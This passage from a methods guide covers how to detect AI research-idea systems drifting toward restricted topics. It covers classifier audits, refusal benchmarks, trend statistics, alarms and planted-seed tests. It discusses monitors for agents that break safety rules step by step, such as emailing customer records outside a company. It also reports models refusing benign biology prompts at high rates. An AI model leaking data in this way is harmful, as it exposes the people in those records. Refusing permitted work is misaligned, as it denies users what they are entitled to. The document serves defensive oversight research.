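| Well below the cut-off | 8,660 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 28 | 66 |

The estimate is 66 restricted ideas in 10,000, or about 0.7%, which supports the explanation that specificity fell. However, it leaves a serious gap in the largest group, the ideas that the classifier rated as harmless. A sample of 250 from this group contained no restricted ideas, but at the 95% confidence level the true share could still be as high as about 1.2%. The group would then contain roughly 100 restricted ideas, more than all the other groups combined.

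A larger random sample would narrow the gap slowly, so it is more efficient to split the big group with a different instrument. The tester could use a second judge, or the distance to the nearest restricted anchor, to pick out the few hundred ideas most likely to be misses, and reviewers could read a larger share of those. The tester should still draw some ideas at random from the remainder, because it would contain any hazard that neither instrument detects.

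A full audit covers the early and late periods of both the novelty run and the comparison run, which makes 2,400 ideas at 600 per set. If that is too many, reviewers should start with the flagged ideas, since auditing those can at least rule out a false trend caused by extra false alarms. Reviewers should label all four sets in the same weeks and in mixed order, because their standards can change too.

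### Why refusal rates mislead in biology

*RefusalBench* shows that refusals can be a poor substitute for a hazard classifier, even though a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests produces them without extra work. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task but name different target proteins: a benign one from humans, a borderline one from a dangerous pathogen, and a dual-use one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

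In the table, a refusal counts as a hazard flag. J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. The control is a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse.

| Model | All prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
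| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished benign prompts from dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for benign prompts more than doubled, while the rate for dual-use prompts was already 100%. A hazard estimate based on refusals would therefore have risen sharply between the two versions, even though the prompts were the same.

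If 0.6% of the ideas in an archive are restricted, even the better models' refusals would mostly be false alarms. If benign prompts stand in for permitted ideas and dual-use prompts for restricted ones, only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals and about 14% of Grok 4.20's would concern restricted ideas.

Refusals also depend on the type of task. On benign prompts about human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. If an archive moved from structure prediction to enzyme design, refusals could therefore rise sharply even if it contained no restricted ideas.

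J is also an imperfect measure of hazard recognition. Weidener and colleagues assigned the tiers by target, and the dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so an outcome rule might permit many of them. This may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of dual-use prompts but 96% of the openly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot show whether refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts were justified.

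Models can also partially comply, helping but adding warnings or leaving out important parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this on 64.3% of dual-use prompts. An idea generator that did the same could write a proposal without its most hazardous step. The proposal might pass the filter, enter the archive and become a parent, and a later generation could restore the missing step.

A model's refusal rate in a chat window is also a poor guide to its behaviour inside an agent. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of *SciHazard*'s hazardous questions, but o3 Deep Research, the research agent built on it, refused only 45.0%. Testers should therefore measure an idea generator's refusal rate within the complete system.

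### Benchmark questions and research ideas

Both benchmarks test how models respond to requests. In an archive, the system writes the proposal itself, and the tester needs to know whether the text falls under a rule. A judge that scores answers accurately may do worse on ideas, because a one-paragraph proposal contains few of the details on *SciHazard*'s checklist. An early idea for a dangerous project would get a low score for E only because nobody has worked out the plan yet.

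Restricted ideas may also make up less than 1% of an archive, whereas a third of *RefusalBench*'s prompts are dual-use and four-fifths of *SciHazard*'s questions are hazardous. A benchmark can show that one judge is clearly better than another, but it contains too few harmless items to distinguish a specificity of 0.98 from one of 0.972. Its harmless items may also be harder or easier to classify than the ideas in a given archive, even if the benchmark sorts its content by risk, as Marshall and colleagues' does.

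Benchmarks also stay the same from one generation to the next, so they cannot show how a judge's accuracy falls as ideas become stranger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is somewhat closer to research work, with 107 evaluations for AI agents, but only two examples are public. For a drift study, a benchmark is best used to choose a judge. The error rates in the correction formula should come from ideas the system produced.

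### Refusals as missing data

An idea can drop out of the data if the generator refuses to write it, the summarizing model refuses to shorten it for embedding, or the judge refuses to label it. Leaving these cases out assumes that refused ideas are like the rest, which is unlikely.

A model's refusal does not prove that an idea is restricted. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, wanted to estimate how many Japanese grant abstracts AI had written. To train a detector, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the abstracts of 49,683 funded projects into bullet points. Claude declined about 200 of them, citing viruses and other content with possible dual-use or weapons concerns, although all the projects were publicly funded and had published summaries.

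The missing share, about 0.4%, was too small to matter for detecting AI-written text, but it could matter a great deal in a drift study, since the early prevalence in the worked example was only 0.6%. The refusals also clustered by subject, so if an archive moved toward virology, more ideas would go missing from the part the tester most needs to examine.

A tester can bound the effect of refusals on the estimated share by counting every refused idea first as permitted and then as restricted. The figures below are invented and assume that the remaining ideas are labeled correctly.

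| For every 10,000 ideas | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled restricted | 57 | 57 |
| Refused by the judge | 40 | 120 |
| Prevalence if all refused ideas are permitted | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| Prevalence if all refused ideas are restricted | 0.97% | 1.77% |

Someone who dropped the refused ideas would report no change in the prevalence of restricted ideas. With the refused ideas included, prevalence could have tripled, from 0.57% to 1.77%, if the ideas refused early were all permitted and those refused late were all restricted. It could also have fallen if the reverse were true.

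When the judge or the summarizing model refuses, reviewers can read the idea's text themselves. With 40 or 120 cases per 10,000, they can read all of them, which removes the uncertainty. A second judge that refuses less often could also label these cases, but its error rates would need to be measured separately.

When the generator refuses a prompt, there is no idea to label. The tester can run the same prompt several more times and label the ideas that result, although these may be milder than the one the model declined to write. A different model might answer the prompt, but its ideas would reflect its own tendencies. The tester should therefore report upper and lower limits on the restricted share for each generation, along with the number of generator refusals. If the limits for early and late generations overlap, the tester cannot conclude from the labels alone that drift occurred.

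## Telling a trend from noise over many generations

In an idea archive, the share of restricted ideas can rise for many generations by chance. A rise is therefore weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, even when a tester has labelled the ideas from every generation and corrected for classifier errors.

### Why a rising line is weak evidence

An archive keeps ideas from earlier generations. If it admits 50 ideas per generation, it holds 1,000 after generation 20, and 950 of those were already there after generation 19. Neighbouring points on a plot of the archive's restricted share therefore come from almost the same data, and a burst of restricted ideas in generation 6 will keep that share high long afterwards. Plotting the share among each generation's new proposals instead removes this carry-over.

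New proposals depend on one another, because offspring resemble their parents. Suppose that one of 50 proposals is restricted, happens to score well and becomes a parent. If its lineage doubles each generation, the restricted share rises from 2% to 16% in three generations. A lineage about soil chemistry could have spread the same way by chance, so the rise is only weak evidence that the novelty reward favours restricted topics.

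Ordinary trend tests assume that observations are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this kind of assumption is hard to justify for deployed language models, because earlier outputs and feedback shape later prompts. An idea archive creates the same dependence by design, because earlier ideas are used to prompt later ones.

### Comparing slopes between runs

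The simplest remedy is to treat each whole run as one observation. The tester starts several novelty runs and several comparison runs, each with its own archive and random seed. For each run, the tester fits a line to the restricted share of new proposals over the generations, then compares the slopes of the two groups. If the tester expects the share to level off, they can replace the slope with the difference between early and late generations, provided they choose this measure beforehand.

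Here are invented slopes from ten runs of 40 generations, with 500 ideas per generation. They are in percentage points per ten generations.

| Type of run | Slopes of the five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Comparison | 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.1 |

If the novelty reward made no difference, any five of the ten runs could equally well have been the novelty runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 16 of them give a gap of at least 0.4 in either direction. The probability of such a gap by chance is therefore 16/252, or 6.3%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

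Ideas in the same run are affected by the same chance events, so they are not independent. A tester who pooled all 200,000 ideas as if they were independent would find the same gap to be about eight standard errors wide and mistake it for overwhelming evidence. Producing more ideas per run would make each run's slope estimate more precise but would not remove the differences between runs.

This test needs at least four runs of each type. With three of each, there are only 20 ways to divide the runs, so even a perfect separation has a 10% probability of occurring by chance. With four of each, that probability is 2/70, or 2.9%.

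### How many ideas a study needs

Restricted ideas are rare, so studies also need many ideas. To tell a share p₁ from a share p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent ideas. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For 0.5% and 1.0%,

n = 7.84 · (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

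Ideas from the same lineage are not independent. If each lineage contributes m ideas, and the labels of two ideas in a lineage have a correlation of r, the tester has to multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

With ten ideas per lineage and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7, so each group needs about 17,000 ideas. The correlation is an assumption, which a tester could replace with an estimate from a pilot run. The next table shows how the number of ideas needed changes with the correlation.

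| Ideas per lineage | Correlation within a lineage | Design effect | Ideas needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 6,800 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 17,000 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 16,000 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 73,000 |

Measuring drift requires four groups of ideas, early and late from both the novelty runs and the comparison runs, while the figures above compare only two. Drift is the change in the novelty runs minus the change in the comparison runs. If the share rises from 0.5% to 1.0% in the novelty runs and stays at 0.5% in the comparison runs, each group needs about 7,800 independent ideas. With a design effect of 3.7, the total across all four groups is about 115,000 ideas. Differences between runs would raise it further.

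Many operators would lack the resources for this and may have to settle for detecting larger changes. Telling 0.5% from 2.0% takes only about 860 independent ideas per group. A study that can only detect a fourfold rise is still useful, as long as the operators report that limit and do not present a failure to find drift as evidence that there was none.

A tester who finds no restricted ideas among n independent ones can still put an upper limit on the restricted share. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If none of 600 ideas is restricted, the share is therefore probably below 0.5%.

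The published run of The AI Scientist on grokking has 50 ideas. Even if none is restricted, the upper limit on the system's true share of restricted ideas is almost 6%, because a system with that share would produce such a run one time in 20. Dependence between ideas raises this limit. With a design effect of 3.7, 600 ideas carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, so the limit when none is restricted rises from 0.5% to about 1.9%.

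### Raising an alarm during a run

An operator of a live system cannot wait for ten finished runs. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, follows a single run and adds up small excesses over the expected level, so a slow rise can set it off even if no single generation stands out. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the standard formula:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ₀ − δ)

Zₜ is the number of flagged ideas in generation t, μ₀ is the number expected if nothing has changed, and δ is a small allowance for noise. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. When it reaches a threshold h, it triggers an alarm and resets to zero.

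In an invented example, a system makes 200 proposals per generation, and the classifier normally flags four of them. The operator wants to detect a rise to six and sets δ to 1 and h to 8. Each generation then adds its number of flags minus 5 to the running sum.

| Generation | Flagged ideas | Flags minus 5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
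| 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 9, alarm |

Eight or more flags turn up by chance in about one generation in 20, so neither generation 7 nor generation 9 would be strong evidence of a trend on its own. With these settings and independent flags, a false alarm occurs about once in 170 generations, and a rise to an average of six flags per generation takes about eight generations to detect. But if flags cluster among siblings with a design effect of 3.7, false alarms occur about once in 20 generations.

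An alarm does not identify the cause, so the operator still has to audit the flagged ideas and look at a comparison run.

**Setting the threshold.** A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. One version of the alarm adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is if the change has happened than if it hasn't. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, relies on a classical guarantee for this version. If the threshold is the natural logarithm of γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ observations, so a threshold of 6.9 gives an average wait of at least about 1,000. The classical theory assumes independent observations, but the paper argues that it remains a reliable approximation for dependent ones.

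*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models for fairness, tested thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on 48 runs with an injected change. None detected the change in every run. The average detection delays leave out the runs that a threshold missed, so a strict threshold looks faster than it is. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and argues that users should fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, then calibrate the threshold on change-free data from their own setting. For an idea archive, comparison runs could supply those data.

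The alarm also needs a starting period without drift to define the normal level. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for declining quality in long conversations with language models. In one of its tests, no configuration detected more than 6.7% of the changes, because quality had been falling since the first turn and the reference period already contained the decline. Further tests removed this early decline, but a CUSUM still caught only 6 of 18 changing conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. That monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. An archive's reference period could also contain the drift if the restricted share starts rising in generation 2, so the expected level should come from earlier runs.

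If an operator runs an ordinary significance test after every generation and stops when the p-value falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. One test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this in systems where a language model scores another model's output. A 5% test repeated at every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

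The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of planned looks, so with 20 looks each test has to reach 0.25%. This controls these errors but makes each test less sensitive. Li instead uses a method that permits a look at any time. It is similar to betting that a change has occurred, starting with one unit of money. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The operator can check the balance after each generation and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. The bets must account for dependence between ideas, or the 5% limit no longer holds.

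The rates of false alarms and missed changes also depend on the choice of statistic. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. The population stability index, common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200 records. Maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of distributions described earlier, gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every real change, each of which affected just one of the 14 columns. A few restricted ideas in a large archive are a similarly local change, so a tester should check that the measure detects a simulated case before taking the lack of an alarm as evidence of no drift.

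### Forecasting with an absorbing Markov chain

A forecast could give an operator more time to respond than an alarm. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts when an AI agent will break a safety rule through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might read customer records, save them to a file and then email them outside the company.

The researchers ran agents based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and coding tasks and collected 357 traces, which are records of everything an agent did. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules turn these three observations into one of five risk levels. The next table gives the estimated chance of moving from one level to another in a single step.

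| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. This chain is absorbing because an agent that reaches "violated" stays there. The table gives the risk over several steps by multiplication. An agent at "mild" can violate a rule immediately, stay at "mild" and then violate one, or pass through "elevated":

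0.13 + 0.74 · 0.13 + 0.13 · 0.07 ≈ 0.24

So the risk is about 24% within two steps, and Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate 46.3% within five. Their monitor looks up this kind of probability for the agent's current level and task type, and intervenes if it is too high.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate a rule. This follows from their state definitions, in which levels almost never fall, every level has some path to "violated", and a trace can end only there. Given enough steps, any such chain is certain to reach "violated", however small the risk per step. But real agents finish their tasks, after an average of 8.3 steps in this study. If a state had a 7% chance per step of a violation and a 7% chance of finishing safely, the eventual risk would be 50% instead of 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that the result applies to agents that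 run indefinitely, and they base the monitor on a limited number of steps.

On 72 test traces, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations (36 of 38) and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe traces (4 of 34). It gave an average warning of 3.7 steps. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. But the type of task may explain most of the monitor's success:

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation |
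|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every trace in the first two rows, without looking at what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%). This is about as good as the monitor's result on the test traces. The labels are also rough, because the classifier detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether the email contained any. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the chain adds much to knowing the task.

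Someone could build a similar chain for idea lineages, with states such as "far from the restricted region", "near it" and "restricted". This would require several assumptions that the work on office agents does not test.

- The chances of moving between states would have to stay the same from one generation to the next. A growing archive changes which ideas score as novel, so they may not.
- A child's state would have to depend only on its parent's state. Even for agents, a statistical test rejected this property, although a model that also used the previous state detected violations no better. Ideas that combine two parents need a more complex model.
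- An agent's trace is a single path, but a lineage branches, so its risk also grows with the number of children.
- A restricted idea can have permitted children, so "restricted" is not absorbing. "This lineage has produced a restricted idea" is absorbing, but then the certainty of eventual failure comes back by definition. The chain should include extinction as a second end state.

Rare events also make the rate of drift hard to estimate. More than half of the agent traces contained a violation, but entries into the restricted region could be much rarer. If only 0.5% of children enter it, a record of 2,000 births contains about ten entries, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%. Planted seeds could produce more entries, but these might not be typical. For now, an absorbing chain seems more useful for deciding which lineages reviewers should read first than for predicting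 when a system will produce a restricted idea.

### When reviewers or model judges change

A trend can also come from the people or models that label the ideas. The same reviewer or judge may start to rate the same idea differently, which is called rater drift. The tester can check for this by resubmitting an unchanged idea as a control item.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both waves, but the participants did not know this in advance. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

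The paper's title overstates the certainty of this result. The 95% interval for the rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance, and its statistical significance depended on how the researchers treated outliers. At this level of noise, a study would need about 200 participants to detect a true rise of 0.44 with 80% power. There is much stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable. A change in one person's rating would have to be about 4.4 points to clearly exceed that person's ordinary inconsistency.

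The control item still changed the study's main conclusion. After the first wave, the researchers tuned their idea selector to the participants' ratings, and the ideas it chose for the second wave scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted each participant's change on the control item, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The correction is noisy because it uses only one item per person, and Zhang and colleagues say that several repeated controls would give better estimates.

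A drift study can use the same method by hiding perhaps 20 control ideas, some of them close to the boundary of the rule, in each batch that reviewers label. If reviewers mark more of the controls as restricted in later batches, they have become stricter, and part of any rise in the restricted share comes from that change in labeling.

Model judges need controls too, because providers can replace a model without notice. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 inexpensive model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They used prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model alters the answer. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This kind of test can detect a change in the judge model,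 but it doesn't show whether the judge's labels changed as a result.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured how changing a judge model's version affects its scores. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning proposals. The table shows score shifts in standard deviations, and its last column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

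| Judge | Shift in average score | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. This failure doesn't show in its average score. Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of a judge with about 200 calls on control proposals before anyone uses it. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the operator should not use the judge. If the order of the proposals has changed, the operator should rescore everything with the same version. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. They set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of the data, but applied them unchanged to two further pairs of models.

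Reusing the same controls requires fewer labels because each control is compared with itself. Detecting the small fall in specificity from the earlier example would take more than 5,000 labelled ideas per period if each period used a fresh sample. If a judge instead labelled the same 1,000 permitted controls in both periods, and eight changed from "permitted" to "restricted" while none changed the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be under 1%. A judge whose answers vary between calls would produce changes in both directions, so the tester would need more controls or repeated calls.

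Li's system combines controls with continuous monitoring. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items, and a separate alarm tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. If this alarm goes off before the main one or within a set period after it, the system attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A calibrated method related to the CUSUM detected the same change only 8% of the time.

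Even a judge that stays the same may make more mistakes on unfamiliar ideas, and fixed controls cannot detect this, so the tester still has to audit ideas from late generations. The tester can add the audited ideas to the control set for later generations, while keeping the original controls so that results remain comparable across generations.

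## Testing the system with planted ideas

A drift study that only observes a system depends on events that may be very rare. Suppose that 0.5% of proposals are restricted and that the hazard filter stops 95% of those. Then only one proposal in 4,000 is a restricted idea that enters the archive, and a system that makes 50 proposals per generation would need 8,000 generations to collect 100 such ideas. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem for language models. Test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions, so a rare behaviour can occur in use even if it never occurred in testing.

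A tester can deliberately add an idea, called a planted seed, to the archive and see what the system generates from it, rather than wait for such an idea to appear. Evolution researchers use a similar method called a replay experiment, in which they restart a search many times from a saved state and count how often it reaches a given outcome. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, evolved small programs to solve a number-sorting problem, and only 3 of 1,000 ordinary runs found a perfect solution. They then restarted one of the successful runs 100 times from each generation. About 1% of the restarts from generation 38 succeeded, compared with 40% from generation 39, although the best program's score was the same in both generations. A system could likewise become much more likely to produce restricted ideas before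 its archive contains any.

Planting restarts the search from a state it never reached. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay, and they strongly recommend running ordinary replays alongside it as a baseline.

### Three tests with different purposes

| Test | What the tester adds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection test | Known restricted items, among the ideas that the monitor checks | The share that the monitor catches |
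| Boundary test | Ideas near the restricted region, in a copy of the archive | Whether their descendants move inward or away |
| Restricted-goal test | A restricted research goal, at the outset | Whether the system refuses |

The adversarial research goals Google gave its AI Co-Scientist and the hazardous tasks in the benchmark SciSafetyBench are both examples of the restricted-goal test. This test is useful for judging misuse but of little use for measuring drift, because the tester has already chosen the topic. A system that refuses every hazardous goal could still move from soil chemistry into a restricted topic over 100 generations, while one that accepts such goals might never leave soil chemistry on its own.

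The detection test has a long history outside AI. Software testers in the 1970s added known bugs to programs to see how many a test would find. Many airports now project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags, because real weapons appear too rarely to measure how well security officers detect them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats.

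Planted items make it easier to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, because an ordinary sample from an idea archive contains so few restricted ideas. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted items, its sensitivity to items of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The items need only name a topic in general terms, and the tester has to remove them before the system generates new ideas from them.

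The airport research also shows why a catch rate can be too high. Officers may catch some of the projected images by recognising that they are fake. When 51 officers rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a bag. Planted ideas should therefore match the format and style of the system's own, and reviewers should try to pick them out before the test begins.

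Human reviewers may also become more alert when they see more hazards. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Planting hazardous ideas makes hazards a larger share of what reviewers see, so reviewers may catch a higher percentage of them in a test than in ordinary work. A classifier that labels each idea separately does not have this problem.

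### How to run the boundary test

When the restricted topic is a real hazard, the seeds should be permitted ideas just outside the restricted region. This lets the tester see which way the descendants move without writing anything hazardous.

1. **Copy the archive.** Save the complete archive and its settings at one generation, and work on isolated copies that cannot run experiments. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend complete snapshots because restarting from a small sample of a population can bias the results.
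2. **Match the seeds.** Pair each seed near the restricted region with a harmless seed near the edge of a permitted topic. The two should have similar lengths, quality scores and novelty scores, and the archive should hold about as few ideas on the permitted topic as on the restricted one.
3. **Assign at random.** Draw lots to decide which copy receives which seed, and whether it runs with or without the novelty reward. Leave some copies unseeded.
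4. **Fix the length.** Run every copy for the same number of generations, chosen beforehand.
5. **Label blind.** Follow the audit procedure above, and hide the seed and the run from reviewers as well.
6. **Remove the seeded archives.** After the analysis, delete the copies with their logs and embeddings, along with any model trained on them. Keep the counts, and check that nothing from the test has entered the live archive.

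The harmless seeds show how often descendants cross into any nearby topic. Here are invented results for the share of descendants that crossed.

| Seed | With the novelty reward | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the restricted region | 24% | 10% | 14 points |
| Near a permitted topic | 21% | 9% | 12 points |

The novelty reward pushed descendants across whichever boundary was nearby. Only two of the 14 points are specific to the restricted region, and those two could be due to chance. As in the example with matched anchors, the 14 points still count as drift, but the likely remedy is to keep the system further from the boundary.

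Sheth and colleagues point out that small changes to the starting conditions of an open-ended system can cascade, and their effects become mixed with everything else the search does. This makes it hard to tell what caused a particular result in any such test. The tester should therefore compare groups of runs instead of single runs, as with the slopes.

### Whether restricted ideas multiply

An idea that crosses the boundary and has no successors is a much smaller problem than one that founds a growing lineage. Epidemiologists measure the equivalent for a disease with the reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects. For an archive, it is the mean number of admitted restricted offspring per restricted parent:

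R = s · a

Here s is the average number of times the system selects a restricted idea as a parent, with one offspring each time. The share of those offspring that are both restricted and admitted is a. The average has to include restricted ideas that the system never selects, or R will be too high. If an offspring has two restricted parents, each parent should get half the credit.

Suppose that the system selects a restricted idea three times and that 15% of the offspring are restricted and admitted. Then R = 3 · 0.15 = 0.45. The seed has 0.45 such offspring on average, they have 0.45² in turn, and the expected size of the whole lineage is

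1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8

The lineage therefore dies out after about 1.8 ideas on average, including the seed. At 40%, R is 1.2, so each round of offspring is on average a fifth larger than the one before. After ten rounds, the average lineage contains about 32 ideas.

Many lineages still die out when R is above 1. If every restricted idea becomes a parent exactly three times and R is 1.2, chance alone ends 56% of lineages. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability of extinction as 1/R for an outbreak that starts from one case, which would be 83% here. That formula suits outbreaks in which the number of new infections varies more from case to case. One seed that leaves no descendants is therefore very weak evidence that R is below 1.

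A novelty bonus could change either factor, as these invented numbers show.

| Effect of the novelty bonus | Selections, s | Restricted and admitted, a | R | Average lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 1.8 ideas |
| The seed has few neighbours, so the system selects it more often | 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 4 ideas |
| Offspring in the sparse region pass the novelty threshold more often | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 4 ideas |
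| Both of these | 5 | 25% | 1.25 | Grows |
| Offspring have to differ from their parent, so more leave the region | 3 | 5% | 0.15 | 1.2 ideas |

The first two effects make the lineage grow only when they act together. The last effect works against that growth, and only a test can show which is stronger in a given system.

R will probably also fall as a lineage grows, because its members become one another's nearest neighbours and lower one another's novelty scores. Other limits can stop growth too. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models how selected claims lead to further claims in groups of language-model agents, notes that limited context and task length cap growth even when each claim produces more than one successor. An R of 1.2 in the first few generations therefore does not mean that restricted ideas will take over the archive.

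The filter also affects R. If it blocks every restricted offspring, R is zero no matter how many the system proposes. The tester should therefore report both R and the number of restricted proposals per restricted parent before filtering.

Evolutionary computing has an older planting test that measures selection alone. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) places a single best solution on a grid of 400 positions and measures how long its copies take to fill the grid, averaged over 1,000 simulations. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) explains that turning off random variation leaves selection as the only influence. The test does not transfer directly to a novelty-driven archive, because an exact copy would score close to zero for novelty. A tester can instead measure selection by comparing how often the system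 chooses a seed and its harmless partner as parents.

### Estimating the reproduction number

The number of restricted ideas in an archive is not enough to estimate R, because some descend from earlier restricted ideas while the language model wrote others from permitted material. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, describe the same problem with monkeypox. A rise in cases could mean that the virus spreads more easily between people, or that more people catch it from animals. Planted seeds help because the tester knows where each lineage began.

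If R is below 1 and the lineages have ended, their average size is enough to estimate it:

R = 1 − 1 / (average lineage size)

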